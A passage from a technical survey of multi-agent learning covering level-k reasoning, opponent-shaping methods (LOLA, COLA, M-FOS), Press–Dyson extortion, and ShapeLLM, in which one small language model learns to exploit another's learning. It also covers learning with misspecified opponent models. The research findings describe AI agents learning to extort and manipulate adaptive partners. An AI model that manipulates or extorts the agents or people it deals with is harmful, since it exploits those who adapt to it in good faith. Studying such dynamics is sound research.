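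Even these pairings don't quite match the case level-k theory describes, because the partners were also learning. Neither set of experiments includes a player who stays at level 1, although playing against one would be the natural test for an agent built to exploit or accommodate bounded rationality.

In *Strat-Reasoner*, He, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write out four things before each move: what the opponent was trying to do last turn, what the opponent expects it to do now, what it intends to do, and what the opponent will do next. The training program had access to the opponent's written reasoning, and it rewarded the model when its guesses matched. Scores rose by an average of 22.1 percent across several games, and from 58 to 80 out of 100 in a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. Without the reward for accurate guesses, the four-part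 reasoning did not lift the model above the baseline methods in Hanabi, so the benefit seems to come from checking the guesses against what the opponent wrote. The opponents in the competitive tests were a search program and an equilibrium player, both fixed, so it remains open whether the model can recognise an opponent that looks only a few steps ahead and adjust to it.

### Does a higher level always do better?

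Wen and colleagues state that in GR2 higher-level strategies weakly dominate lower-level ones. Weak dominance means doing at least as well against every possible opponent, and better against some. If this held, an agent could reason as deeply as its computer allowed and never do worse than if it had reasoned less deeply.

The paper derives the claim from a much narrower result. If agents don't randomise, and a level k agent has reached a Nash equilibrium, then all higher levels will play that equilibrium too. This seems right, since the best reply to an equilibrium action is the matching equilibrium action. But the result compares the levels only when they all play the same equilibrium, and doesn't show how they fare against an opponent who isn't playing it. Wen and colleagues offer no separate proof that the broader claim follows from this result.

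Reasoning more steps ahead can lower a player's payoff, even in simple games. In Zhang and Sarkar's bargaining game, a level 1 player who meets a level 0 opponent gets everything the opponent left unclaimed. A level 2 player makes the same claim as the level 0 opponent, so their claims overlap and both get nothing. Reasoning too far ahead also hurts people in the guessing contest. When the winning number is about 22, a level 2 guess wins, while a level 4 guess of 9.9 is too low.

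GR2's results can't support the claim, because the extra training term described above pushes each level to beat the one two below it, so the algorithm enforces part of what the experiments would have to show. Even so, level 4 agents failed to converge in the guessing contest, which Wen and colleagues attribute to noise that builds up along the chain of replies. Ma and colleagues compared policies trained with zero, one and two rounds of anticipated replies (levels 1, 2 and 3 in the usual count). Two rounds were generally the worst, and no depth was best in every case. They also suspect noise, and add that repeating one round over thousands of updates already amounts to looking far ahead.

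A level $k$ policy has no performance guarantee against any opponent except one at level $k-1$. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *R2-B2*, prove a limited advantage for deeper reasoning in repeated games where players must discover their payoffs by trial. They measure *regret*, the gap between what an agent earned and what the best single action would have earned in hindsight. An agent's average regret falls to zero faster if it reasons at level 2 or higher and exactly one level above the others. The agent must also reproduce the others' reasoning correctly, starting from their level 0 strategy, and each level adds computation. If an agent knows neither its opponent's level nor the opponent's level 0 strategy, Dai and colleagues have it play at level 0 by default.

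## Agents that anticipate and steer another agent's learning

GR2 and related methods predict what an opponent will do next. When the opponent is still learning, an agent can also predict how the opponent's policy will change, and choose its own actions partly to influence that change. It may accept a short-term loss to do so. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*.

### LOLA

Most later work starts from LOLA, a method that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Two agents have policy parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and their expected total rewards are $V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ and $V^2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. A naive learner climbs $V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. A LOLA agent instead climbs

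$$V^1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_2 V^2(\theta_1,\theta_2),$$

which is its reward after the opponent has taken one naive learning step of size $\eta$. (The symbol $\nabla_2$ means the gradient with respect to $\theta_2$.) The step $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, because what the opponent learns depends on how agent 1 treats it. If the step is small, a straight-line approximation will do:

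$$V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2) \approx V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^\top \nabla_2 V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\theta_1$ gives the direction in which agent 1 should move:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_1 V^1}_{\text{own reward}} + \underbrace{(\nabla_1 \Delta\theta_2)^\top \nabla_2 V^1}_{\text{shaping}} + \underbrace{(\nabla_1\nabla_2 V^1)\,\Delta\theta_2}_{\text{anticipation}}$$

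The own-reward term is the ordinary policy gradient. The shaping term multiplies how much a change in agent 1's behaviour would alter the opponent's next update by how much agent 1 would gain from that shift in the opponent's parameters. The anticipation term corrects for the update the opponent would make anyway. Keeping the anticipation term and dropping the shaping term gives essentially the K-level policy gradient at $k=2$. Foerster and colleagues instead kept the shaping term and dropped the anticipation term.

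A stripped-down repeated prisoner's dilemma shows what the shaping term does. Suppose agent 1 defects after any defection, and after a cooperation it cooperates with probability $r$. The opponent cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the long-run rewards per round are

$$V^1 = 1 + 4q - rq - rq^2, \qquad V^2 = 1 - q + 4rq - rq^2.$$

At $r=0.2$, $q=0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the own-reward term for $r$ is −0.75 because returning a favour lowers agent 1's reward, so a naive agent 1 reduces $r$ towards zero. The opponent's gradient is −0.4, so it moves towards defection as well. Each unit of $r$ raises the opponent's gradient by 3, and each unit of $q$ raises agent 1's reward by 3.6, so the shaping term is 0.1 × 3 × 3.6 = 1.08. The anticipation term adds 0.08, which brings the total to +0.41, and the LOLA agent raises $r$. Once $r$ passes one third,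 the opponent gains from cooperating more and learns to do so. If the opponent learns too slowly, with $\eta$ below about 0.065, the loss from returning favours outweighs the other two terms and the LOLA agent lowers $r$ too.

In the real experiments, each agent had five parameters: its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The payoffs were years in prison, with −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when only one player defected. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents ended up playing *tit-for-tat* (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move) 81 percent of the time, against 21 percent for pairs of naive learners. Mixed pairings gave these average rewards per round:

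| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

An agent does better by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever of the two the other agent uses. A naive learner also does better against a LOLA agent than against another naive learner, though it gains less than the LOLA agent does. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. This is level-k reasoning applied to learning rules instead of actions, and here the extra level made both players slightly worse off. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that there would be no arms race towards higher orders. However, they had tested only methods that follow local gradients, and they left other ways of exploiting a LOLA agent to future work.

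In the Coin Game, a small grid world, a player earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. When LOLA agents could read each other's parameters, about 80 percent of the coins they took were their own colour. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, the figure fell to about 60 percent, not far above the 50 percent for agents that take every coin they can.

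### Two LOLA agents are wrong about each other

A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is naive. When two of them meet, both are mistaken, and each expects the other to give way. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, built a simple game in which this hurts. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push with forces $x$ and $y$. Each wants the forces to cancel but would rather pedal forwards, so their losses (which they want to be low) are

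$$L^1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L^2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y.$$

Naive learners settle where $x+y=1$, with an average loss of zero. A LOLA rider pushes harder because it predicts that a naive partner will then ease off. When both riders use LOLA, both push harder and neither eases off. With a step size of 0.1, they settle at $x+y=4/3$, where the average loss is 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

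Their fix, *stable opponent shaping*, keeps the whole anticipation term and multiplies the shaping term by a number $p$ between 0 and 1. The algorithm lowers $p$ when full shaping would push the update too far against the direction given by anticipation alone. It also lowers $p$ as the agents approach a resting point of the game. With small enough steps, agents that start near a stable resting point are guaranteed to converge. The agents reached the right line in all 300 runs of the tandem game, and in the prisoner's dilemma they played tit-for-tat as often as LOLA agents did.

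Stable opponent shaping limits the damage from the false assumption but leaves the assumption in place. One could try to remove it by assuming a LOLA opponent, then a second-order one, and so on until the computed update stops changing. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) show in *COLA* that it may never stop changing. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, starting from $x=y=0$, the update is 2 for a naive learner, 6 for LOLA, and 14, 30 and so on at higher orders.

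COLA (consistent LOLA) skips the ladder. It trains two neural networks to output a pair of updates $f_1$ and $f_2$, each of which is the right shaping step given the other:

$$f_1 = \alpha \nabla_1 V^1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = \alpha \nabla_2 V^2(\theta_1 + f_1, \theta_2).$$

This works even where the ladder diverges, and the resulting agents learn stably at step sizes that make LOLA agents fly apart.

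The surprising part is that consistency doesn't cure the arrogance. Willi and colleagues give an exact solution for the tandem game with a step size of 1, $f_1=f_2=-2(x+y+1)$. At the line where both riders should rest, it tells each of them to move by −4. They give a second exact solution, $f_1=f_2=-\tfrac12(x+y-2)$, which tells each rider to move by +0.5 from the same place. So two agents can understand each other perfectly and still push each other off a good outcome. And if each solved the equations correctly but picked a different solution, they would be wrong about each other all over again. (In practice, separate training runs found similar solutions.)

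Small technical choices also affected the results. In a game of chicken where each driver loses 100 in a crash, LOLA agents that used the straight-line approximation crashed when they assumed a large learning step, as did agents trained with stable opponent shaping. LOLA agents that used the exact derivative swerved. In the prisoner's dilemma, every method led to mutual defection when the assumed step was small, as in the worked example.

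All these methods need second derivatives, which are expensive and noisy to estimate from play. *Advantage Alignment* avoids them. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, describe it as an ordinary policy gradient with one change to the *advantage* $A_t$, the amount by which an action beats the agent's average in that situation. For two players, agent 1 uses

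$$A^{*}_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. The bracket adds up how well things have recently gone for agent 1. If it equals 2 and $\beta\gamma$ is 0.3, each point of the opponent's advantage counts as 0.6 of agent 1's own. If it equals −2, the same point counts as −0.6, and agent 1 will pay to do harm. The formula thus builds in reciprocity. It also needs an estimate of the opponent's advantage, which means knowing what the opponent is after.

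Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment with eight players (five companies and three investors) in a simulated economy under climate risk. The original simulation did not pose a social dilemma, so they made spending on climate mitigation 70 times as effective. In that version, Advantage Alignment produced the highest total wealth, ahead of standard learners with strong incentives to invest in green companies, while spending less on mitigation. This is encouraging evidence that shaping can work with more than two players, although the simulation had to be modified to create a social dilemma.

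### Extortion

LOLA looks one learning step ahead. An agent that could plan over hundreds of its opponent's steps might find something nastier. William Press and Freeman Dyson proved in 2012 that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can single-handedly fix how the two players divide the gains from cooperation. The following strategy does so with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| Last round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating |
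|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Over a long game, the extortioner's average gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the opponent's, however the opponent plays.

The proof is short. In a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so its chance of cooperating next minus what it has just done (1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting) must average zero. In the order of the table, these differences are −4/26, −13/26, +7/26 and 0. In the same four cases, the extortioner's payoff above 1 minus three times the opponent's payoff above 1 is 2 − 6 = −4, −1 − 12 = −13, 4 + 3 = 7, and 0. These are the differences multiplied by 26, so they must also average zero.

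The opponent can choose how much to cooperate, but not how to split the proceeds:

| How often the opponent cooperates | Extortioner's reward | Opponent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A naive learner's reward rises as it cooperates more, so it learns to cooperate fully and receives 1.91, although mutual cooperation would give it 3. Extortion only works on an opponent that adapts. An opponent that keeps defecting limits the extortioner to 1, and two players who both use the strategy in the table end up defecting forever.

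### Shaping by trial and error

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that discovered extortion on its own. Their method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. In each move of this game, the agent chooses a policy, plays a full repeated prisoner's dilemma with it, and lets the opponent update. The agent's reward is its total across all the updates. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the agent without a formula for how the opponent learns.

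With the prison-sentence payoffs, M-FOS scored −0.51 a round against a naive learner, far better than the −1 of mutual cooperation. Given these payoffs, the naive learner can have scored at most −1.98, about the same as under mutual defection. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the opponent had learned to cooperate, then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection. M-FOS, which looked further ahead than LOLA, also exploited a LOLA agent, scoring −0.73 and leaving it with at most −1.54.

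M-FOS agents that Lu and colleagues trained against each other cooperated and earned −1.01. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) states that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit naive learners when trained against them, and learns to reciprocate when trained against itself.

### ShapeLLM: one language model shapes another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) examines whether language models can steer each other's learning. Its method, ShapeLLM, builds on a simplified version of M-FOS from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023). That version uses a single recurrent network whose memory carries over from one opponent update to the next. Language models have no such memory, so ShapeLLM puts the information that memory would hold into the prompt as text.

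Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and each move was a single token such as "C" or "D". The experiment ran as follows:

1. The two models play an episode of 20 rounds. The naive learner's prompt contains the rules and the result of the previous round. The shaper's prompt also contains a running count of every outcome so far.
2. After each episode, the naive learner updates its weights to raise its own reward. The shaper's weights stay as they are.
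3. After five episodes, the shaper updates its weights to raise its total reward over all five. Its running count then starts afresh.
4. When training ends, the pair plays 100 more games, which give the final scores.

The shaper's results are averages over five random seeds:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
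| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0, so the shaper's score was close to the maximum. The opponent did worse than it would have under extortion, which never pushes the opponent's average below 1, the payoff for mutual defection. It could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the opponent could have averaged 0 by choosing at random, but it lost nearly every round.

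These two results therefore reflect the naive learner's weakness as much as the shaper's skill. A plausible explanation is that a policy gradient learner learns only from actions it tries. Once the shaper had led it to cooperate nearly every time, it rarely observed the payoff from defecting.

In Chicken, by contrast, the opponent's behaviour makes sense. When two naive learners played each other, one always ended up driving straight, for a reward of 3, and the other swerving, for a reward of 1, with the roles falling at random. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, and from then on swerving was the opponent's best response.

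In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hare, for a payoff of 1 each. With a shaper present, every run ended with both players hunting stag, for a payoff of 4 each, which was also the shaper's best outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, shaping led to cooperation only after Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. Giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs didn't work, because its best policy was then to cooperate while the opponent defected.

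The shaper sees more than its opponent, so the researchers checked whether this extra information alone explained its success. They gave a naive learner a count of the outcomes in the current episode. This changed nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the better-informed player scored higher, 2.60 to 1.38, but only because the letters used for the opponent's moves happened to make the opponent likely to swerve at the start. With different letters, the better-informed player lost every time, 1 to 3.

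The main results held whether opponents started out more cooperative or less. Rewording the prompt weakened them somewhat in some cases. When the prompt showed the payoffs as a table, the shaper's score in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50, while its opponent scored 0.53. Listing the moves in reverse order made both models so predictable at first that the researchers had to add a reward for exploration. Even with that reward, one in five runs of the game of chicken ended with both players swerving.

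The experiments have more serious limits. They cover one model with about two billion parameters, very small by current standards, in games with two players, two moves and no conversation. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be better shapers or harder to exploit. They adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game and often for each opponent. Each shaper trained against the same opponent it later exploited, so the results don't show that it could shape an unfamiliar one. No shaper faced another shaper. The opponent also had to keep updating its weights on its games with the shaper, which a model with fixed weights does not do.

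### Adapting within a conversation

Fixed weights don't rule out shaping, because a language model also adapts to what it reads in its context. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied this kind of adaptation in small sequence models, trained from scratch on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They started from an account of cooperation by Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, who had found a way to train agents that take others' learning into account without second derivatives. The account has three steps:

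1. Against a naive learner, the best policy is extortion.
2. When two agents capable of extortion meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and they end up cooperating.
3. A population therefore needs both kinds of opponent. Naive learners make extortion worth learning, which pulls agents away from mutual defection, and the other extortioners then turn it into cooperation.

Weis and colleagues wanted the same result without dividing the agents into naive learners and shapers. Their agents played 100-round games, half against another learning agent and half against a simple fixed opponent defined by five randomly drawn probabilities. Nothing told an agent which kind it was facing, so it had to work this out from the play. One version used a standard actor-critic method. The other trained a model to predict the whole sequence of actions and rewards, and chose actions by

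$$\pi(a|x) \propto p(a|x)\, e^{\beta \hat{Q}(x,a)},$$

where $x$ is the history of the game, $p$ is the model's prediction of its own next action, and $\hat{Q}$ is the reward it expects after simulating the rest of the game. This is the quantal response formula with the agent's habits as a starting point. (In theory such agents settle into a subjective embedded equilibrium, a relative of Nash equilibrium that rests on each agent's own predictions.)

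Both versions learned to cooperate, but two ablations ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents trained only against each other, without the fixed opponents, so nothing rewarded them for working out an opponent's strategy during play. In the other, they trained in the mixed pool but were told at the start of each game whom they were facing, so they had no need to work it out. In both cases, the agents had little reason to learn to adapt within a game, and an opponent can't shape an agent that doesn't adapt.

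The researchers then studied the process in stages. They first trained an agent on the fixed opponents alone, and it learned to identify an opponent and switch to a best response within the game. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, exploiting the frozen agent's adaptation to take the larger share of the reward. Finally, they trained two of these extorting agents against each other. Within each game, each agent's attempts at extortion made the other more cooperative. The weight updates reinforced this, and both agents learned to cooperate over training.

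Two players who always followed the extortion strategy in the table above would defect forever. Weis and colleagues' agents escaped this because they kept adapting within and between games, so extortion was a stage on the way to cooperation.

Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models might learn to cooperate in the same way, since they already adapt in context and train on diverse data. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence so far comes from small networks playing one two-player game. The vulnerability to extortion seems more likely to carry over. The frozen agent could be extorted because it adapted well to whomever it met, and people generally want assistants to adapt well too.

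### Manipulation or a route to cooperation

Shaping looks like manipulation in the M-FOS and ShapeLLM results, but like a way to reach cooperation in the results of Foerster, Meulemans and Weis. The methods are closely related, so the difference must come from the circumstances.

Whether shaping harms or helps the opponent depends mostly on the game's payoffs. Matching pennies is zero-sum, so a shaper can gain only at its opponent's expense. In the stag hunt, the same outcome is best for both agents, and shaping solves a coordination problem that two naive learners usually can't. In mixed-motive games, shaping can either harm or help the opponent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how M-FOS exploited naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma but led a naive partner to cooperate in the Coin Game.

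In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome seems to depend on whether both agents can shape each other's learning equally far ahead. A naive learner's reward rose from −1.99 to −1.54 when it met a LOLA agent, which looks one step ahead. Against M-FOS, which plans over many updates, it gained next to nothing, and against ShapeLLM it did far worse than if both had defected. The LOLA agent's own ability to shape didn't protect it from M-FOS. Evenly matched pairs cooperated, whether they were two LOLA agents, two M-FOS agents or two agents from the mixed pool.

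The training opponents determine which of these situations an agent prepares for. A shaper trained only against naive learners has no incentive to stop at a fair split. Adding other shapers gives it one, although the ablations by Weis and colleagues show that training only against other learning agents is not enough either.

A potential victim can also protect itself by noticing when it earns less than its guaranteed value and falling back on the policy that secures that value. Such a learner could not be held at 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma or −0.99 in matching pennies. This defence would not stop ordinary extortion, which leaves the victim 1.91 where the guarantee is only 1. To get more, the victim has to be willing to reject a deal that is better than nothing, as people often do when offered an insultingly small share.

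The evidence for the hopeful reading is also limited because the agents that learned to cooperate used the same algorithm as their partners and usually trained with them. Agents from different developers would have neither advantage. In the one clear mismatch among these results, M-FOS against LOLA, one agent exploited the other.

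## What a wrong model of the opponent costs, and why it can persist

The LOLA agent that lost to M-FOS had a wrong model: it assumed that its opponent was a naive learner. Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out exactly what a mistake of this kind costs. Suppose level 0 plays rock, so that level 1 plays paper, level 2 scissors and level 3 rock again. The row player earns the following per round:

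| | Against level 0 (rock) | Against level 1 (paper) | Against level 2 (scissors) | Against level 3 (rock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 0** | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| **Level 1** | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Level 2** | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Level 3** | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| **Equilibrium mix** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a level 2 player beats level 1 but loses to levels 0 and 3, while level 1 beats both of them. If levels were distributed as in the cognitive hierarchy model with $\tau = 1.5$, 35.2 percent of players would choose rock, 38.3 percent paper and 26.5 percent scissors. Paper would then earn about 0.09 a round, scissors 0.03 and rock −0.12. Level 1, which plays paper, would therefore do best, and level 3, which plays rock, would do worse than a player who chose at random.

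The equilibrium mix earns 0 against every opponent, so a model of the opponent is worth using only if the agent earns more by using it. An agent that plays the move that beats its prediction wins when the prediction is right and ties or loses when it is wrong. If wrong predictions split evenly between ties and losses, the agent comes out ahead once it is right more than a third of the time. If they all lead to losses, it has to be right more than half the time. An agent that is right 45 percent of the time therefore earns an average of 0.175 a round in the first case and loses 0.10 in the second. The losses come from opponents who reason one level deeper than the agent, and an opponent who can steer the agent's predictions will try to cause them.

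In other games the threshold depends on the payoffs. In the stag hunt, hunting stag yields 6 more than hunting hare if the partner turns up and 4 less otherwise, so a prediction that the partner will come has to be right more than 40 percent of the time to be worth acting on. In chicken, a prediction that the other driver will swerve has to be right more than 90 percent of the time, which is the break-even point worked out earlier.

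### A bound for a single round

Let $\hat q$ be the predicted probabilities of the opponent's actions and $q$ the true ones. A standard measure of the error is the *total variation distance*,

$$\delta = \tfrac12 \sum_b |\hat q(b) - q(b)|,$$

which is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Let $R$ be the gap between the agent's highest and lowest possible payoffs, and $u(a,q)$ its expected payoff from action $a$. An agent that best-responds to its prediction then loses at most $2\delta R$ compared with the best response to the truth:

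1. For any action $a$, the payoffs $u(a,\hat q)$ and $u(a,q)$ differ by at most $\delta R$, because only $\delta$ of the probability moves, and moving it changes the payoff by at most $R$ per unit.
2. Let $\hat a$ be the best response to the prediction and $a^*$ the best response to the truth. By definition, $u(\hat a,\hat q) \ge u(a^*,\hat q)$.
3. Using step 1 on each side of this inequality gives
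$$u(\hat a,q) \;\ge\; u(\hat a,\hat q)-\delta R \;\ge\; u(a^*,\hat q)-\delta R \;\ge\; u(a^*,q)-2\delta R.$$

The loss can be as large as the bound. In matching pennies with payoffs of +1 and −1, suppose the matching player expects a fair coin and plays heads, but the opponent plays tails 60 percent of the time. Then $\delta = 0.1$, $R = 2$ and the bound is 0.4. Heads earns −0.2 on average and tails would have earned +0.2, so the loss is also 0.4.

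Usually the loss is smaller, and it depends as much on whether the error changes the agent's choice as on the size of the error. Suppose a stag hunter expects the partner to come with probability 0.9 when the true probability is 0.5. This large error does no harm, because stag is the better choice at either probability. A hunter who expects 0.45 when the truth is 0.35 makes a much smaller error, but hunts stag for an average payoff of 3.5 when hare would have given 4.

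### Longer games

Errors can compound over many rounds, because an early surprise may lead into situations that the model considered unlikely. Suppose that after every possible history the prediction for the next round is off by at most $\varepsilon$. By round $t$ the predicted and true distributions over whole histories can differ by $t\varepsilon$. Repeating the three steps for each round's payoff and adding up gives a loss over $T$ rounds of at most

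$$2R(\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon + \dots + T\varepsilon) = \varepsilon R\,T(T+1).$$

With an error of 1 percent a round, the bound on the loss is 1.1$R$ over 10 rounds, out of a possible 10$R$. Over 100 rounds it is 101$R$, which is useless because the agent can lose at most 100$R$. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, note the general fact behind this: the total variation distance between two predictions of the next $k$ rounds never shrinks as $k$ grows. If neither the opponent nor the model of it reacts to the history, the errors don't compound, and the loss is at most $2\varepsilon RT$. Quadratic growth is a danger with opponents that remember, such as one that defects forever after a single defection.

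This loss is different from exploitability. It compares the agent's earnings with the most it could have earned against the opponent it actually met, whereas exploitability concerns an opponent trained to beat it. Against the earlier opponent that plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, the two measures rank policies differently:

| Policy | Earnings | Loss against the best response | Exploitability |
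|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Equilibrium mix | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

### Beliefs that nothing tests

The bound for long games requires accurate predictions after every history, including those that the agent's own policy never leads to. But experience only corrects predictions about situations that come up. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a resting point for players who learn this way. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player best-responds to their beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens when the players follow their policies but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) calls such untested false beliefs "superstitions".

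For example, suppose an agent can work alone for a payoff of 2, or ask a partner for help. It gets 3 if the partner helps and 0 if the partner refuses. The partner gains by helping and would always help, but the agent thinks the chance is one half. It therefore expects 1.5 from asking and works alone. Every round it gets 1 less than it could have, and because it never asks, it never observes anything that contradicts its model.

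A more patient agent might ask once to find out, depending on what "one half" means. If the agent thinks half of all partners always help and the rest never do, one request reveals which kind it has. The agent loses 0.5 on average by asking, but the expected gain is 0.5 in every later round. If the agent thinks every partner decides independently each time, with a one-half chance of helping, it learns nothing from asking and so never asks. An opponent model that outputs a single probability doesn't distinguish these cases, so an agent that relies on it can't tell when an experiment is worthwhile.

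Knowing what the partner wants would also help correct the false belief. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) studies players who use information about their opponents' payoffs to judge how they would respond to untried moves. An agent that knew its partner gained by helping, and expected the partner to act on this, would give up the false belief without any experiment. Knowing the partner's payoffs is less useful when the partner is boundedly rational, because it may not act on its interests.

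### When no available model is right

A model can also stay wrong as evidence against it accumulates. A rock-paper-scissors agent, for example, might model only three kinds of opponent, each of which plays one move 80 percent of the time and the other two 10 percent each. Level 0 favors rock, level 1 paper and level 2 scissors. The agent's real opponent plays rock 45 percent of the time, paper 15 percent and scissors 40 percent, so it fits none of the three.

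A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and raises it when the hypothesis predicted the latest move better than the others did. In the long run it settles on the hypothesis $\theta$ with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth,

$$D(q\,\|\,q_\theta) = \sum_b q(b)\log\frac{q(b)}{q_\theta(b)}.$$

This is 0.36 for level 0, 0.98 for level 1 and 0.46 for level 2, so the agent becomes certain that it faces level 0 and always plays paper. It expects to earn 0.7 a round but earns 0.05, when playing rock would have earned it 0.25.

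In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) built an equilibrium concept on this kind of learning. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player best-responds to the belief that fits best, by the same measure, among those the player considers possible. The best fit can depend on how everyone plays, including that player, so beliefs and policies must be solved for together. Nash and self-confirming equilibrium are the special cases in which the players' models are correctly specified, meaning the truth is among the possibilities they consider.

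The gap between 0.7 and 0.05 is a clear sign that something is wrong with the rock-paper-scissors agent's model, but Bayesian updating only ranks the hypotheses against each other and never rejects them all. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* analyses players who regularly test their current hypothesis against their opponents' recent actions, and who reject it and adopt a new one when it fails. Their play is then close to equilibrium most of the time.

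Two learners can even sustain each other's wrong models. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes a game in which two players each choose A or B and earn 1 each if their choices differ, and 0 if they match. Both use *fictitious play*, which means they count the other's past moves, treat the counts as fixed probabilities and best-respond. Both begin with a count of 1 for A and $\sqrt2$ for B, so both expect B and play A. The counts become 2 and $\sqrt2$, so both now expect A and play B. They keep alternating together and earn 0 in every round.

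Each player's estimate approaches 50:50, which is the right frequency and also the game's mixed equilibrium. Each expects to earn about 0.5 and could earn 1 by noticing the pattern, but the model can't represent patterns. Some randomness would help. Fudenberg and Levine note that players who use a noisy best response, such as the softmax, earn on average in the long run at least about as much as they would from the best fixed reply to the opponent's overall frequencies, which here is 0.5.

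### Learning with a grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which learning does work. The players repeat the same game forever, see each other's actions and know their own payoffs, though not necessarily anyone else's. Each starts with beliefs about the others' policies, updates them by Bayes' rule and maximises its expected discounted reward. The crucial condition is a *grain of truth*, which means that each player must give some positive probability, however small, to the policies the others are really using. Then the players' predictions of future play become accurate, and play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

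Even a tiny grain of truth limits a player's prediction errors. If the player gives the truth an initial probability $w$, the errors in its next-round predictions, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, total at most $\log(1/w)$ on average over the whole game. When $w$ is one in a million, this bound is 13.8. Pinsker's inequality, $D \ge 2\delta^2$, relates the divergence $D$ in a round to the error $\delta$ in the predicted probabilities. It implies that predictions are off by more than 10 percentage points in at most about 690 rounds on average, however long the game lasts.

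A grain of truth is easy to supply in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or forever, and will defect permanently after any defection. A player who thinks the other will probably defect first in round 20 does best to defect in round 19. That policy is of the same kind, so the other player already considered it possible.

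Even with a grain of truth, the players' beliefs about untried moves can stay wrong. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that they reach a good equilibrium rather than a bad one. Two hunters who are each sure that the other will hunt hare satisfy all its conditions, and they hunt hare forever. The theorem assumes an infinite horizon, and Sandroni and Werlang's *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* shows that the same condition does not guarantee approximate equilibrium play in long but finite games.

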